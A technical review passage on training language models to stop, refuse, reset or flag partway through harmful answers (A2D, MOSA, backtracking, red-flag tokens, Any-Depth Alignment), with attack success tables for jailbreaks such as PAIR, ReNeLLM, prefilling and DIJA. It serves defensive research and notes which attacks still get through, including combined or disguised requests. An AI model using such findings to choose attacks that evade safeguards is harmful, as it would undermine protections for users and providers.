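According to the A2D project page, a masked token inside a harmful span gets [EOS] as its target, and any other token keeps its original target. The paper also mentions harmful spans in places, but its training algorithm checks only which set the pair belongs to. If the pair is in the harmful set, every masked position gets [EOS], including those in a polite opening sentence.

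*BeaverTails*, the paper that introduced the dataset, reports safety labels for 333,963 question-and-answer pairs. These labels don't show which sentence is dangerous, so the data would not support anything finer than the whole pair.

If 40 tokens of a 200-token answer are harmful, a mask rate of 0.5 produces about 100 [EOS] targets, and about 80 of them fall on harmless tokens. The model can learn from this to recognize an answer that belongs to a harmful exchange, but training doesn't directly show it where an acceptable answer turns harmful. If it does stop near that point, it must have inferred the boundary by comparing many harmful answers with many safe ones.

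This crude labeling may well help block attacks. Most words in a set of dangerous instructions are ordinary, so a model that suppressed only the conspicuous ones would leave much of the content in place. The drawback is that when an answer is mostly useful but has one bad sentence, the useful part is labeled for suppression too. Human annotators or another model could mark only the harmful spans, but this would take more work, and many of the boundaries would be disputable. Jeung and colleagues do not compare the two kinds of label, so it is unclear whether the finer kind would be worth the extra work.

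### Settings and cost

Jeung and colleagues trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) with a batch size of 16. They used the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.1.

They did not update the full weights of the models. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves each large weight matrix W as it is and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

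B and A are narrow matrices whose shared dimension is the rank r. Here r = 32 and α = 64, so the correction is multiplied by α/r = 2. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the correction has about 262,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

The paper's main text gives the dataset size as 30,000 examples from BeaverTails, but its appendix gives 3,021, described as the whole BeaverTails test set and split into 1,733 harmful pairs and 1,288 retain pairs. The appendix is more likely to be right, since its figure is more specific and its parts add up. The larger number may be the size of the release that includes the test set, though ten passes over 3,021 pairs would also give a similar number, 30,210. Reproducing the training would take roughly 1,900 updates with the smaller dataset and 19,000 with the larger. If the smaller figure is correct, 57% of the training pairs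 are harmful, and the BeaverTails test set is not a fair test of the resulting models because they were trained on it.

A2D takes no more computation per example than ordinary fine-tuning, because it only swaps one target token for another. Jeung and colleagues measured a single training iteration on LLaDA with 320 tokens of text. A2D took 9.7 trillion arithmetic operations, the same number as refusal training or fine-tuning on safe answers. VRPO, the preference training behind LLaDA-1.5, took 29.0 trillion.

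The factor of three is about what one would expect. With LoRA, the backward pass that computes the updates takes roughly as much compute as the forward pass that makes the predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning runs one of each per example. Preference training compares two answers, so it runs two of each, plus two forward passes through a frozen copy of the model, which makes six passes instead of two.

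Training on 3,021 examples for ten epochs, at 9.7 trillion operations per example, takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the model itself. A2D also adds no computation to text generation, because the decoding program is unchanged.

### Why the end token

In principle, any token could serve as the signal to stop. Jeung and colleagues trained versions with three alternatives: a reserved symbol that occurs in no training text, the common word "the" and the less common word "claim". They then measured general knowledge with MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, programming with MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and mathematics. The last three rows are attack success rates, and all figures are percentages:

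| Test | Reserved symbol | "the" | "claim" | [EOS] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 60.5 | 55.7 | 55.3 | 63.2 |
| Mathematics | 28.6 | 28.6 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| MBPP | 31.4 | 31.0 | 37.8 | 38.0 |
| PAIR | 13.8 | 15.0 | 13.8 | 12.5 |
| ReNeLLM | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 17.5 |
| DIJA | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The four tokens performed almost equally well against the attacks. The percentages are consistent with the 160 HarmBench requests used in the main tests. If those requests were used here too, the number of successful DIJA attacks ranged only from two to five, depending on the token. Most of the safety therefore comes from the training scheme rather than the choice of token.

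The choice of token makes more difference to the model's remaining capabilities. [EOS] scores almost eight points above "claim" on MMLU and about seven above the reserved symbol on MBPP, but "claim" does slightly better in mathematics and equally well in programming. Jeung and colleagues suggest that models already produce long runs of [EOS] in safe contexts, so learning to produce more of them changes little else. That fits the results for "the", which appears in almost every sentence and which the model now also has to write where it makes no sense. But the explanation is a guess, as they say, and it doesn't account for why "claim" lowers the MMLU score so much and other scores so little.

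[EOS] is also more practical than a word because existing decoding programs already strip it from the output. The user sees a short or empty answer instead of a string of "the the the", but gets no explanation unless the service adds one.

A reserved symbol would have the advantage, not shown in the table, of being unambiguous. [EOS] at the end of a canvas can mean that the answer was short or that it was turning harmful, and a program can't tell which from the token alone. In this test, though, using a reserved symbol lowered scores by about three points on MMLU and seven on MBPP.

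The case for [EOS] could weaken as developers change how they pad. Kim and colleagues, including Jeung, Jeon and No, who also worked on A2D, replace [EOS] padding with a cycle of other tokens. Liu and colleagues pad with a single new token, [VOID], and keep one [EOS] per training example, which they always mask so that the model has to predict it. With either method, [EOS] appears once per answer in the tuning data and never in long runs.

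If training with [EOS] preserves most of a model's ability because the model is already familiar with those runs, A2D should reduce ability more in a model that doesn't use [EOS] as padding. The success rates in the table suggest that it would still block attacks, since even a symbol the model had never seen worked nearly as well. The signal might also be easier to read, because [EOS] would no longer double as padding.

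### Which positions to train

A2D sets targets at random positions throughout the answer. Xie, Song and Luo (2026) argue in *Where to Start Alignment?* for concentrating on the middle instead. Their method, MOSA, also relies on an end token.

Their argument has two parts, both based on experiments on LLaDA. They placed a short phrase in the answers to 100 harmful questions, at the start or at position 40, 80, 120 or 160, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers for harmfulness. The later the phrase appeared, the more often the attack succeeded. When the phrase was at the start, the model often began to comply and then went back to refusing. When it was in the middle, the model would begin with a refusal and then drop it to stay consistent with what came later.

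Xie and colleagues also tested whether an attacker who controls only the request can influence the middle of the response. They used GCG, a gradient-based search, to try to make the model produce a chosen phrase at a chosen position. This worked for 33% of questions when the position was the first token and for 2% when it was the thirtieth. They attribute the difference to LLaDA's tendency to fill in answers roughly from left to right, which they observed with both harmless and harmful prompts. On this view, the middle matters most for safety and is hard for attackers to influence, while the defender can train any position.

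MOSA trains the model to place a refusal somewhere between positions 20 and 60. Each refusal in its list ends with an end token, so that a harmful opening can't run on for long. For every training question, the code picks one safe sentence s⁺ and one harmful sentence s⁻, slides each along the window, and takes the placement where the model finds it most likely. The reward is the difference:

$$R = \max_k \sum_j \log p_{k+j-1}(s^{+}_j) \;-\; \max_k \sum_j \log p_{k+j-1}(s^{-}_j)$$

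Here p at position k + j − 1 is the model's probability for the j-th token of the sentence when the sentence starts at position k. If the best placement of the safe sentence has a log-probability of −3 and that of the harmful one −12, the reward is 9. Xie and colleagues class this as reinforcement learning, though they compute the reward directly from the model's probabilities rather than from finished answers. In their training run, the reward settled at around 15 to 18. A reward of 15 means the safe sentence is about three million times as likely as the harmful one.

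MOSA has no retain set. To discourage changes to the model in general, it subtracts from the reward 0.05 times the KL divergence between the model and a frozen copy of the original. The training data are 3,000 harmful questions, without answers, from the SORRY-Bench collection. Training ran for one epoch, which took about 12 minutes on two A100 graphics processors.

The best evidence for MOSA is a comparison with a model that had the same training aimed at the first tokens. Xie and colleagues tested eight attacks in which the attacker controls only the request, using questions from AdvBench and HarmBench and two different judges. The attacks succeeded 57% to 80% of the time on the original LLaDA, 22% to 36% after training on the first tokens, and 2% to 15% with MOSA. MOSA lowered LLaDA's ability scores only slightly, from 69.8 to 68.3 on GSM8K and from 32.8 to 30.4 on HumanEval, a programming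 test. It did worst against attacks that hide the request in a story or a metaphor, which Xie and colleagues attribute to a shortage of such requests in the training data.

The claim that the middle matters most is harder to accept. Wang and colleagues found, on the same model, that a compliant phrase did the most damage at the start of the answer and steadily less further along. The two experiments used different questions and judges, but the most likely reason for the conflict is that they used different phrases. Xie and colleagues used an affirmative phrase at the start and a phrase that continues a set of instructions everywhere else, so either position or wording could have produced their trend. Wang and colleagues kept the wording fixed, so their result is better evidence of the effect of position.

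The claims about the attacker are also open to doubt. An attacker who fails to force an exact phrase into position 30 may still get harmful text there, since it can follow naturally from a harmful opening. The left-to-right preference may also come partly from the decoding program. When a program commits the most confident predictions first across a long canvas, LLaDA fills the far end with [EOS] early instead of working from left to right.

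MOSA can work even if its premise is false. LLaDA had already learned to refuse at the start of an answer, so more training there added less than training in a region that earlier tuning had barely touched, as shallow alignment alone would predict.

The attacker's access matters more than this dispute when choosing between the methods. Xie and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send requests. They also redirected three of the attacks at the middle of the answer, still using only requests, and these succeeded no more than about 5% of the time. But someone who can write into the answer can put text directly at positions 20 to 60. MOSA's training data include no partly written harmful answers to prepare the model for this, while A2D's data consist largely of such answers.

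Wang and colleagues' results also favor training at every position in the answer, since the compliant phrase still made LLaDA considerably less safe when it came late. MOSA remains a reasonable choice for a service that accepts only requests, and its users at least get a sentence of refusal. It is unclear which of the two methods works better there, because they haven't been compared directly and the two groups used different attacks and judges.

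### A classifier inside the model

Jeung and colleagues offer a way to understand what A2D teaches. They suggest that the model learns to classify the text so far as harmful or harmless, and that [EOS] reports the verdict. The idea follows from the loss. Let X be everything the model can see, and suppose that a share h of the training cases that look like X come from the harmful set. The target in those cases is [EOS]. In the remaining cases it is an ordinary token, which is T with some frequency g(T | X). Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies of the targets, so for any token T other than [EOS], the ideal model has

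$$p([\mathrm{EOS}] \mid X) = h + (1-h)\,g([\mathrm{EOS}] \mid X)$$

$$p(T \mid X) = (1-h)\,g(T \mid X)$$

The probability of a word is thus the product of a safety factor, 1 − h, and a language factor, g. Suppose the probability of harm given the visible text is h = 0.9, and the model would normally give some word a probability of g = 0.6. That word now gets 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, the other words share 0.04, and [EOS] gets 0.90.

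Jeung and colleagues drop the second term of the first equation and treat the [EOS] probability as the probability of harm. This is a fair approximation in the middle of an answer, where [EOS] would normally be very unlikely, but it fails where a harmless answer might be about to end. If the probability of harm, h, is 0.02 and the chance of a normal ending is 0.5, the [EOS] probability is 0.51.

Taken literally, the second equation means that A2D only raises the probability of [EOS] and scales down every other word by the same factor. The word in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.06, but it still holds 60% of the probability that [EOS] leaves over. The harmful continuation would therefore still be available if [EOS] were blocked.

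However, the equations describe an ideal model, and they are weakest on this point. On harmful answers, the loss depends only on the probability of [EOS], not on how the remaining probability is divided among the other words. Training therefore doesn't force the harmful words' share to stay the same or to disappear. The factor g is also uncertain on harmful answers, because the retain set contains safe answers and few canvases that resemble the middle of a harmful one.

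The training process suggests that most of the knowledge survives. A model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. Under cross-entropy, the downward push on a wrong token's score equals the token's current probability. A harmful word at 0.6 therefore gets a strong push at first. By the time [EOS] has reached 0.95 and the word has dropped to about 0.03, the push is twenty times weaker, so training does little to suppress the word further. The small LoRA correction and the modest number of examples also suggest that the knowledge survives, but they don't prove it.

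A more direct check would compare how the model ranks ordinary words in the gaps of harmful answers before and after A2D, but Jeung and colleagues report no such comparison. They argue that the suppression is spread across the harmful text and does not depend on a single [EOS] score, because attacks became no more successful when the prompt also asked for a very long answer or told the model not to use [EOS]. But these additions change only the prompt, and a model that kept the knowledge behind a gate would resist them just as well as one that had lost it. Until someone makes the direct comparison, a defender should assume that A2D holds harmful knowledge back without removing it.

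## Training left-to-right models to stop partway

A left-to-right model's unfinished answer is always a beginning with nothing after it, so training the model to stop partway takes simpler examples than A2D's masked answers. Each example contains a harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer, and whatever the model should produce next. The loss usually excludes the harmful opening, because training on those words would make the model more likely to produce them.

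Researchers disagree about what should come next. Suppose a harmful answer consists of the tokens w₁ to w₆, and the training code cuts it after w₃:

| What the model learns to do | Target after w₃ | Other targets in the same answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End the text | [EOS] | None |
| Switch to a refusal | The whole refusal | In one method, "sorry" at every position |
| Raise a flag | A flag token | The flag at earlier positions; the original probabilities for w₄ to w₆ |
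| Withdraw the answer | A reset token, then a safe answer | None |

### Ending silently

Jeung and colleagues adapted A2D to Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 by giving each model a harmful opening and training it to predict [EOS] at the next position. With x for the request and y₁ to y_k for the opening, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta([\mathrm{EOS}] \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_k)$$

A single [EOS] is enough to end a left-to-right answer. These are the attack success rates before and after training, in percent:

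| Attack | Qwen-2.5 before | Qwen-2.5 after | Llama-3.1 before | Llama-3.1 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed prompts | 2.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 11.9 | 11.3 | 42.5 | 29.4 |
| ReNeLLM | 47.5 | 5.0 | 41.3 | 30.6 |
| Prefilling | 47.5 | 0.0 | 46.3 | 0.0 |

Prefilling stopped working on both models, but rewritten requests often still succeeded. If the test used the same 160 requests as the main experiments, PAIR's successes against Qwen-2.5 fell from 19 to 18, which is no real change. On the diffusion model LLaDA, A2D cut PAIR's success rate from a much higher level to about 12%.

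Jeung and colleagues call this experiment preliminary. The prefilled openings were short, so the zeros don't show what would happen after several hundred harmful tokens. The paper also reports no ability or over-refusal scores for the two models. PAIR still succeeded sometimes, so Llama-3.1 had not simply learned to end every answer immediately, but its answers to harmless requests could still have become worse.

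### Switching to a written refusal

The idea of stopping partway is older than A2D. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) introduced Decoupled Refusal Training, which teaches a model to switch to a refusal at any point in its response. The paper started from a count of refusals under six attacks, in which Llama-3 8B Instruct refused 478 times within its first five tokens and only twice later.

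Each training example has a harmful request q, a safe answer r and a harmful answer h. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(r \mid q, h_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log p_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid q, h_{<t})$$

In the first part, the training code picks a random cut k, shows the model the harmful answer up to that point and trains it to continue with the safe answer. Each example therefore has one switch from the harmful answer to the safe one. The second part trains the model to predict "sorry" at every position of the harmful answer. If "sorry" has a probability of 0.01 at each of six positions, this part adds 6 × 4.6, or about 27.6, to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.6. A left-to-right model computes its predictions for all positions of a training text in one pass, so the extra targets add very little computation.

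The researchers used 3,000 harmful instructions from BeaverTails alongside 60,000 ordinary ones, and people judged the answers. They also tested each part of the loss separately on Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters. The attacker controls only the request in CodeAttack, which hides it in a programming task, and in PAIR. In CompletingAttack the attacker also controls how the request is formatted. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

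| Training | CodeAttack | PAIR | CompletingAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary safety training | 86.0 | 76.0 | 95.0 |
| With one switch per example | 88.0 | 78.0 | 25.0 |
| With "sorry" at every position | 28.0 | 36.0 | 5.0 |
| With both | 21.5 | 24.0 | 4.0 |

Training the model on one switch per example did nothing against disguised requests. Most of the improvement came from training it to switch at every position. Exposure to harmful answers alone doesn't explain this improvement, because preference training on the same safe and harmful answers left CodeAttack about as successful as before.

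Across six attacks, the full method lowered the average success rate from 70.6% to 8.8%, while the average of three ability scores fell only from 81.9 to 81.4. Over-refusal was a much bigger problem than lost ability, rising from 18.8% to 64.0% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous. Adding 200 XSTest questions to the training data lowered over-refusal to 18.0% on the remaining questions but raised the average attack success rate to 13.2%. Because the added questions and the test questions came from the same set, over-refusal may fall less on other harmless questions.

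Later work found that a learned switch to refusal can become less reliable as the harmful text gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested a method from Qi and colleagues that also trains on harmful openings followed by refusals. After 500 tokens of harmful prefilled text, a Gemma-2 model trained this way refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. Without this training, the model almost never refused, so the method helped but was far from reliable at that depth. The comparison did not include Decoupled Refusal Training, which might be more reliable because its targets cover the full length of each harmful answer.

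### Withdrawing the answer

A refusal that comes partway through a response leaves the harmful opening on the screen. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a reset token and then start again. The serving program deletes everything up to and including this token before returning the answer.

To make the examples, they ran a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, on random openings of an unsafe answer until it found one that was already unsafe. With y⁺ for the safe answer and y⁻ for the unsafe one, the loss for the first stage of training is

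$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(\text{reset},\, y^{+} \mid x, y^{-}_{<k}) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)$$

This stage barely changed the models' behavior. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 produced the reset token on only 0.2% of the safety tests. Preference training then rewarded resetting after an unsafe opening and penalized it after a safe one, and the figure rose to 49.9%.

Llama-3 trained to reset gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of 1,033 harmful requests, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets. For the smaller Gemma-2, resets lowered the share from 10.8% to 6.1%. Llama Guard 2 both selected the training data and scored these answers, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Llama-3 reset on about half of the harmful requests even though few of the comparison model's answers were unsafe, so many resets were probably unnecessary. Resets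 delayed the first usable token by about a second on these tests, but the models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

The results under attack were as follows, in percent:

| Attack | Llama-3 without resets | Llama-3 with resets | Gemma-2 without resets | Gemma-2 with resets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefilling | 85.0 | 2.6 | 50.4 | 11.6 |
| GCG | 62.5 | 16.5 | 77.0 | 32.0 |
| AutoDAN | 84.0 | 37.0 | 82.0 | 60.0 |

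AutoDAN, which searches for natural-sounding jailbreak requests, was the most successful attack on both trained models. On Llama-3, the reset token appeared in 84.5% of its attacks, yet 37.0% of them succeeded. These figures add up to 121.5%, so in at least 21.5% of attacks the model reset and then wrote another unsafe answer. After a reset, the context still contains the attacker's request and the text due for deletion. Zhang, Chi and colleagues note that a provider could return a fixed refusal whenever the reset token appears. On these figures, AutoDAN would then have succeeded in at most 15.5% of attacks.

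They also point out that the reset token works like a classifier that runs again at every position, and an attacker has to get past it each time. If the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities and the reset token has a 5% chance at each position, a harmful answer of 50 tokens has a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, chance of reaching its end without a reset. The same arithmetic applies to [EOS], but not when the decoding program always takes the most likely token, because a 5% token then never appears.

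This may partly explain why the models held up well under repeated attempts. When Zhang, Chi and colleagues sampled ten answers to each request, Llama-3 gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of requests without resets and to 16% with them.

Discarding a whole answer is wasteful if only one sentence is harmful. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposed going back to any point in the text and replacing only the harmful part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) simplified this method. The model produces one token that indicates the type of violation and another that indicates how far to go back. The operator can make backtracking more or less likely for each type of violation.

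### Raising a flag

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, left the harmful answer in place and trained the model to mark it. They took a token that the model's vocabulary reserved but never used, and inserted it at a random position i in each harmful answer. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha_1 \sum_{j=k}^{i} \log p_\theta(\text{flag} \mid x, y_{<j}) \;+\; \alpha_2 D_{\text{after}} \;+\; \alpha_3 D_{\text{harmless}}$$

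The first part raises the probability of the flag at positions k (the minimum) through i. The others, D_after and D_harmless, are KL divergences from the original model. D_after compares the two models on the rest of the harmful answer, with the flag included only in the new model's input, and D_harmless compares them on ordinary conversations. The weights α set the balance between the parts. If i is 4 in the six-token answer, the flag goes before w₄, and D_after penalizes any change in the probabilities of w₄ to w₆.

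The method avoids damaging the model by preserving the harmful continuation. Refusal training has to replace a whole answer, while this method adds one token and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. Scores on standard ability tests hardly changed for any of the three small models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained.

They ran 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and counted the defense as successful if the model refused or the flag's probability passed a threshold. By this measure, it stopped nearly all prefilling attacks and nearly all attempts to get a harmful answer by sampling up to 16 times. The threshold was only 0.1% for two of the models and 1% for the third, so the results show that a provider who reads the probabilities could have caught the answers, but not that the models would often have written the flag.

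A provider could also use the flag to recover from hostile fine-tuning. Xhonneux and colleagues stored the training as a separate LoRA correction, let a simulated attacker fine-tune the model on about 100 harmful examples, and then reapplied the correction. The model regained much of its ability to flag harmful answers. A version trained to put the flag only at the start of the answer did much worse in this test, although the two had performed almost equally well against prefilling and repeated sampling.

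### Using the model's internal activations

The remaining methods work on hidden states, the vectors a model computes at each position before turning them into token probabilities.

In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model to turn a harmful answer into a harmless one as it writes, which they call progressive answer detoxification. To get a safe answer to a harmful request, they have a model rewrite the request into a harmless one with similar wording and then answer it. They use that answer if a safety classifier accepts both it and the rewritten request. One part of the loss moves the hidden states of harmful answers toward states that lead to safe text. Another, called the retain loss, is meant to preserve the model's ordinary behavior.

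The model is trained to give a relevant, safe answer instead of a refusal, because attackers who hold the weights can often disable refusal by removing a single direction from the hidden states. A model with many different safe answers should be harder to break this way. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report low or near-zero success rates for six existing attacks on two models, with less over-refusal than before. The drawback is that users may get an answer to a question they didn't ask, without being told.

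*Any-Depth Alignment* detects harmful output without retraining the model. It inserts the special tokens that normally introduce the model's turn, which makes a signal of harmfulness appear. In the version called rethinking, the decoding program pauses at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, adds the special tokens to a temporary copy of the text, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the program returns the refusal and stops. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues. In the other version, a linear classifier detects harmfulness from the hidden states at the inserted tokens, so the model doesn't have to write anything extra.

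To test both versions, the researchers prefilled harmful text from a deliberately misaligned model. The classifier version stopped nearly 100% of answers at every depth up to 2,500 tokens and on every open model tested. Rethinking stopped more than 95% on most well-aligned models. It also worked on Claude Sonnet 4, which without it refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill. On a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, rethinking did worse but the classifier still worked, so that model's hidden states must contain information that isn't reflected in its own refusals.

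### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the user sees | What stays in the context | Effect on ordinary answers | Who must act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End token | A text that breaks off, or nothing | The harmful opening | Not measured on left-to-right models | Nobody |
| Written refusal | The opening, then an apology | Both | Little loss of ability, but many more false refusals without extra data | Nobody |
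| Reset token | Only the new answer | The withdrawn text, while the model writes the new answer | Very few resets | The serving program deletes the text |
| Red flag | Whatever the provider allows | The whole answer and any flag the model writes | Almost none | The provider reads the flag and blocks the answer |
| Progressive detoxification | A related, harmless answer | Everything | Little, with fewer false refusals | Nobody |
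| Any-Depth Alignment | A refusal, or an answer that stops | The text up to the check | Very few false refusals | The provider changes the decoding program |

The last column matters most for a developer who publishes a model's weights. Someone running the model themselves can read the text before a reset token, ignore a red flag, and leave out the checks that Any-Depth Alignment adds. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore exclude this case from the uses of their method. The methods that don't require anyone to act still work in this case, provided the user runs an ordinary decoding program and doesn't retrain the model.

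A company that keeps its weights private has more options. It can also use a more sensitive signal if false alarms do little harm. An unnecessary reset makes the user wait briefly, and an unnecessary flag has no effect until the provider acts on it. An unnecessary [EOS] loses the rest of the answer, and the risk grows with the answer's length. With random sampling and a 0.1% chance of a false [EOS] at each token, about 39% of harmless 500-token answers would be cut short. An end-token defense therefore has to keep that probability extremely low in ordinary text, so the lack of measurements for Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 is a serious gap.

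The reset token is less effective with streaming, where the user sees each word as the model produces it. The program can't take back words the user has already read, so the provider must either delay the output or accept that users will see some harmful text. Any-Depth Alignment has the same problem with text produced between its checks.

None of these methods seems to have become standard for open-weight models, since many of these models still failed when Struppek and colleagues prefilled their answers in 2026.

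### Why a harmful opening is easier to stop than a disguised request

In three of these experiments, each on a different model, the defense weakened some attacks much more than others. The end token stopped prefilling attacks entirely on Llama-3.1 but left PAIR's success rate at 29.4%. On Gemma-2, resets cut the success of prefilling by more than three quarters but that of AutoDAN by only about a quarter. Training one switch per example greatly weakened CompletingAttack on Llama-3 but had no effect on PAIR or CodeAttack.

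Part of the reason is that a prefilling attack looks almost exactly like the training data. Both contain a plainly harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, and the model has been trained on what to output next. An attacker who disguises the request supplies no harmful answer text, so at first the model has only the disguised request to respond to. Any harmful text that follows may be written as a story or a computer program, unlike the direct answers used in training. AutoDAN's results fit this explanation. Gemma-2 produced the reset token in 92.7% of prefilling attacks but in only 23.5% of AutoDAN's, and Zhang, Chi and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN's long requests were too different from anything in the training data.

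The request also contains less information. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that the hidden states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped heavily right after the request and became easier to tell apart as the answer grew longer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report the opposite trend, that the two become harder to tell apart as a model writes more harmful text. The findings are compatible if they differ because of where the researchers measured, since *Any-Depth Alignment* found the clear signal only at the inserted special tokens.

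If ordinary training leaves that signal unused, better training should help with disguised requests too. The classifier version of Any-Depth Alignment reduced the average success of GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and a similar attack from over 50% to below 3%, though its training data included conversations from a jailbreak collection. Decoupled Refusal Training cut PAIR's success from 76% to 24% without such data, mainly by training the model at every position of each harmful answer. A2D's left-to-right version appears to train only the position after the opening, which may be why it did so little against PAIR. That can't be the full explanation, because the same training cut ReNeLLM's success on Qwen-2.5 from 47.5% to 5.0%. An obvious next experiment is to train Llama-3.1 to predict [EOS] at every position.

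A prefilling attack is also easier to stop in time. The attacker wrote everything before the model's first token, so a model that stops there has revealed nothing. With a disguised request, the model itself writes the text that shows the request is harmful, and it may stop only after giving the attacker something useful. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* checked for this by counting an answer as a failure if it contained any harmful step, even when a refusal followed. The success rates hardly changed, because the model nearly always refused before the first harmful step.

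## Testing whether the defense works and what it costs

A developer who has trained a model with A2D needs to know whether it still produces harmful text under attack, and whether it still answers harmless requests in full. The cost matters more than usual for this kind of defense, because a model that ended every answer immediately would be perfectly safe and useless. A reasonable test plan has six steps:

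| Step | What a failure would look like |
| --- | --- |
| Run known attacks before and after training, and on models trained in other ways | High success rates, or a simpler method that does as well |
| Change the decoding order, the answer length and the set of requests | Protection that depends on one setup |
| Aim attacks at the stopping behavior itself | Success rates that climb again |
| Test ordinary abilities | Lower scores, or answers that break off early |
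| Send harmless requests that look harmful | More refusals or empty answers |
| Check the judge and the sample size | Differences due to measurement error or chance |

Jeung and colleagues carried out most of this plan on LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream. They did the least on the last step.

### Five attacks before and after training

Their main test used the 160 HarmBench requests and compared A2D with three other ways of fine-tuning the same models. Refusal training paired harmful prompts from BeaverTails with written refusals. A second version learned only from BeaverTails' safe answers. The third received preference training with VRPO, on pairs from a related dataset. These are the attack success rates on LLaDA, in percent:

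| Attack | Untreated | Refusal training | Safe answers only | VRPO | A2D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed prompts | 14.6 | 5.0 | 44.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 77.5 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 32.3 | 12.3 |
| ReNeLLM | 56.5 | 41.7 | 47.9 | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| Prefilling | 69.6 | 65.8 | 56.9 | 9.0 | 1.9 |
| DIJA | 82.9 | 79.6 | 78.8 | 45.0 | 1.3 |
| Average | 60.2 | 51.5 | 59.3 | 21.6 | 6.8 |

Extra fine-tuning alone doesn't explain A2D's result, since fine-tuning on safe answers barely changed the average. VRPO was a serious competitor, coming within three points of A2D against fixed prompts and ReNeLLM. A2D's biggest lead over VRPO was against DIJA, where the attacker writes part of the answer, as one would expect from A2D's training on partly masked harmful answers. However, VRPO used different data, so comparing the two methods can't isolate the effect of the [EOS] target.

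On the other two models, VRPO and A2D compare as follows:

| Attack | LLaDA-1.5, VRPO | LLaDA-1.5, A2D | Dream, VRPO | Dream, A2D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed prompts | 11.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 50.6 | 11.3 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| ReNeLLM | 51.5 | 22.1 | 28.5 | 9.4 |
| Prefilling | 57.3 | 3.8 | 12.7 | 0.0 |
| DIJA | 72.5 | 3.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

A2D lowered the average from 58.4% to 9.1% on LLaDA-1.5. On Dream, it fell from 40.2% to 2.8% according to the paper, although the five figures in the table average 2.6%.

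ReNeLLM is the most successful remaining attack on all three models, probably for the same reasons that disguised requests were harder to stop in left-to-right models.

The averages make A2D look stronger than it would be in practice, because an attacker can choose the best attack instead of picking one at random. On LLaDA, the best single attack succeeds on 16.7% of requests. An attacker who tries all five would succeed on between 16.7% and 34.3% (the sum of the five rates), depending on how often the attacks succeed on the same requests. Jeung and colleagues don't report this combined rate, which would be more useful to the operator of a public service than the 6.8% average.

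### Other orders, lengths and requests

The main test filled positions in order of confidence. To check the "any-order" part of A2D's name, Jeung and colleagues repeated three of the attacks with five decoding orders. Each cell gives LLaDA's success rate before and after A2D, in percent:

| Decoding order | PAIR | ReNeLLM | DIJA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left to right | 71.3 → 22.5 | 51.9 → 18.8 | 81.3 → 1.3 |
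| Right to left | 76.9 → 8.8 | 54.4 → 7.5 | 79.4 → 0.6 |
| Most confident first | 76.3 → 12.5 | 56.3 → 17.5 | 83.1 → 1.3 |
| Lowest entropy first | 75.0 → 9.4 | 53.1 → 12.5 | 84.4 → 0.6 |
| Random | 73.1 → 18.1 | 58.1 → 10.6 | 76.9 → 1.3 |

DIJA's success rate stays below 4% in every decoding order on all three models. PAIR is more sensitive to the order. Its rates correspond to 36 successes out of 160 requests when decoding from left to right and 14 when decoding from right to left, a difference too large to attribute to chance. LLaDA-1.5 shows the same pattern. The spread of [EOS] through the canvas may explain the difference. Right-to-left decoding starts where [EOS] is already likely, and each [EOS] it commits makes the next one more likely. When decoding runs from left to right, the opening words are committed first, and under PAIR they may look harmless.

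An operator should therefore test the decoding order the service uses. Many programs decode LLaDA in blocks from left to right. The table doesn't include this combination, but its left-to-right row suggests that PAIR might work better there than in the main test. The decoding program worked normally in all these runs, so they don't show what happens when an attacker interferes with it.

A2D kept PAIR's success rate against LLaDA-1.5 low at every answer length tested, up to 512 tokens. The other methods' results varied erratically with length. Refusal training did worse than no treatment at 256 tokens, and the version trained on safe answers did worse at 64 tokens than at 128 or 256. A developer who tested either method at a single length could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

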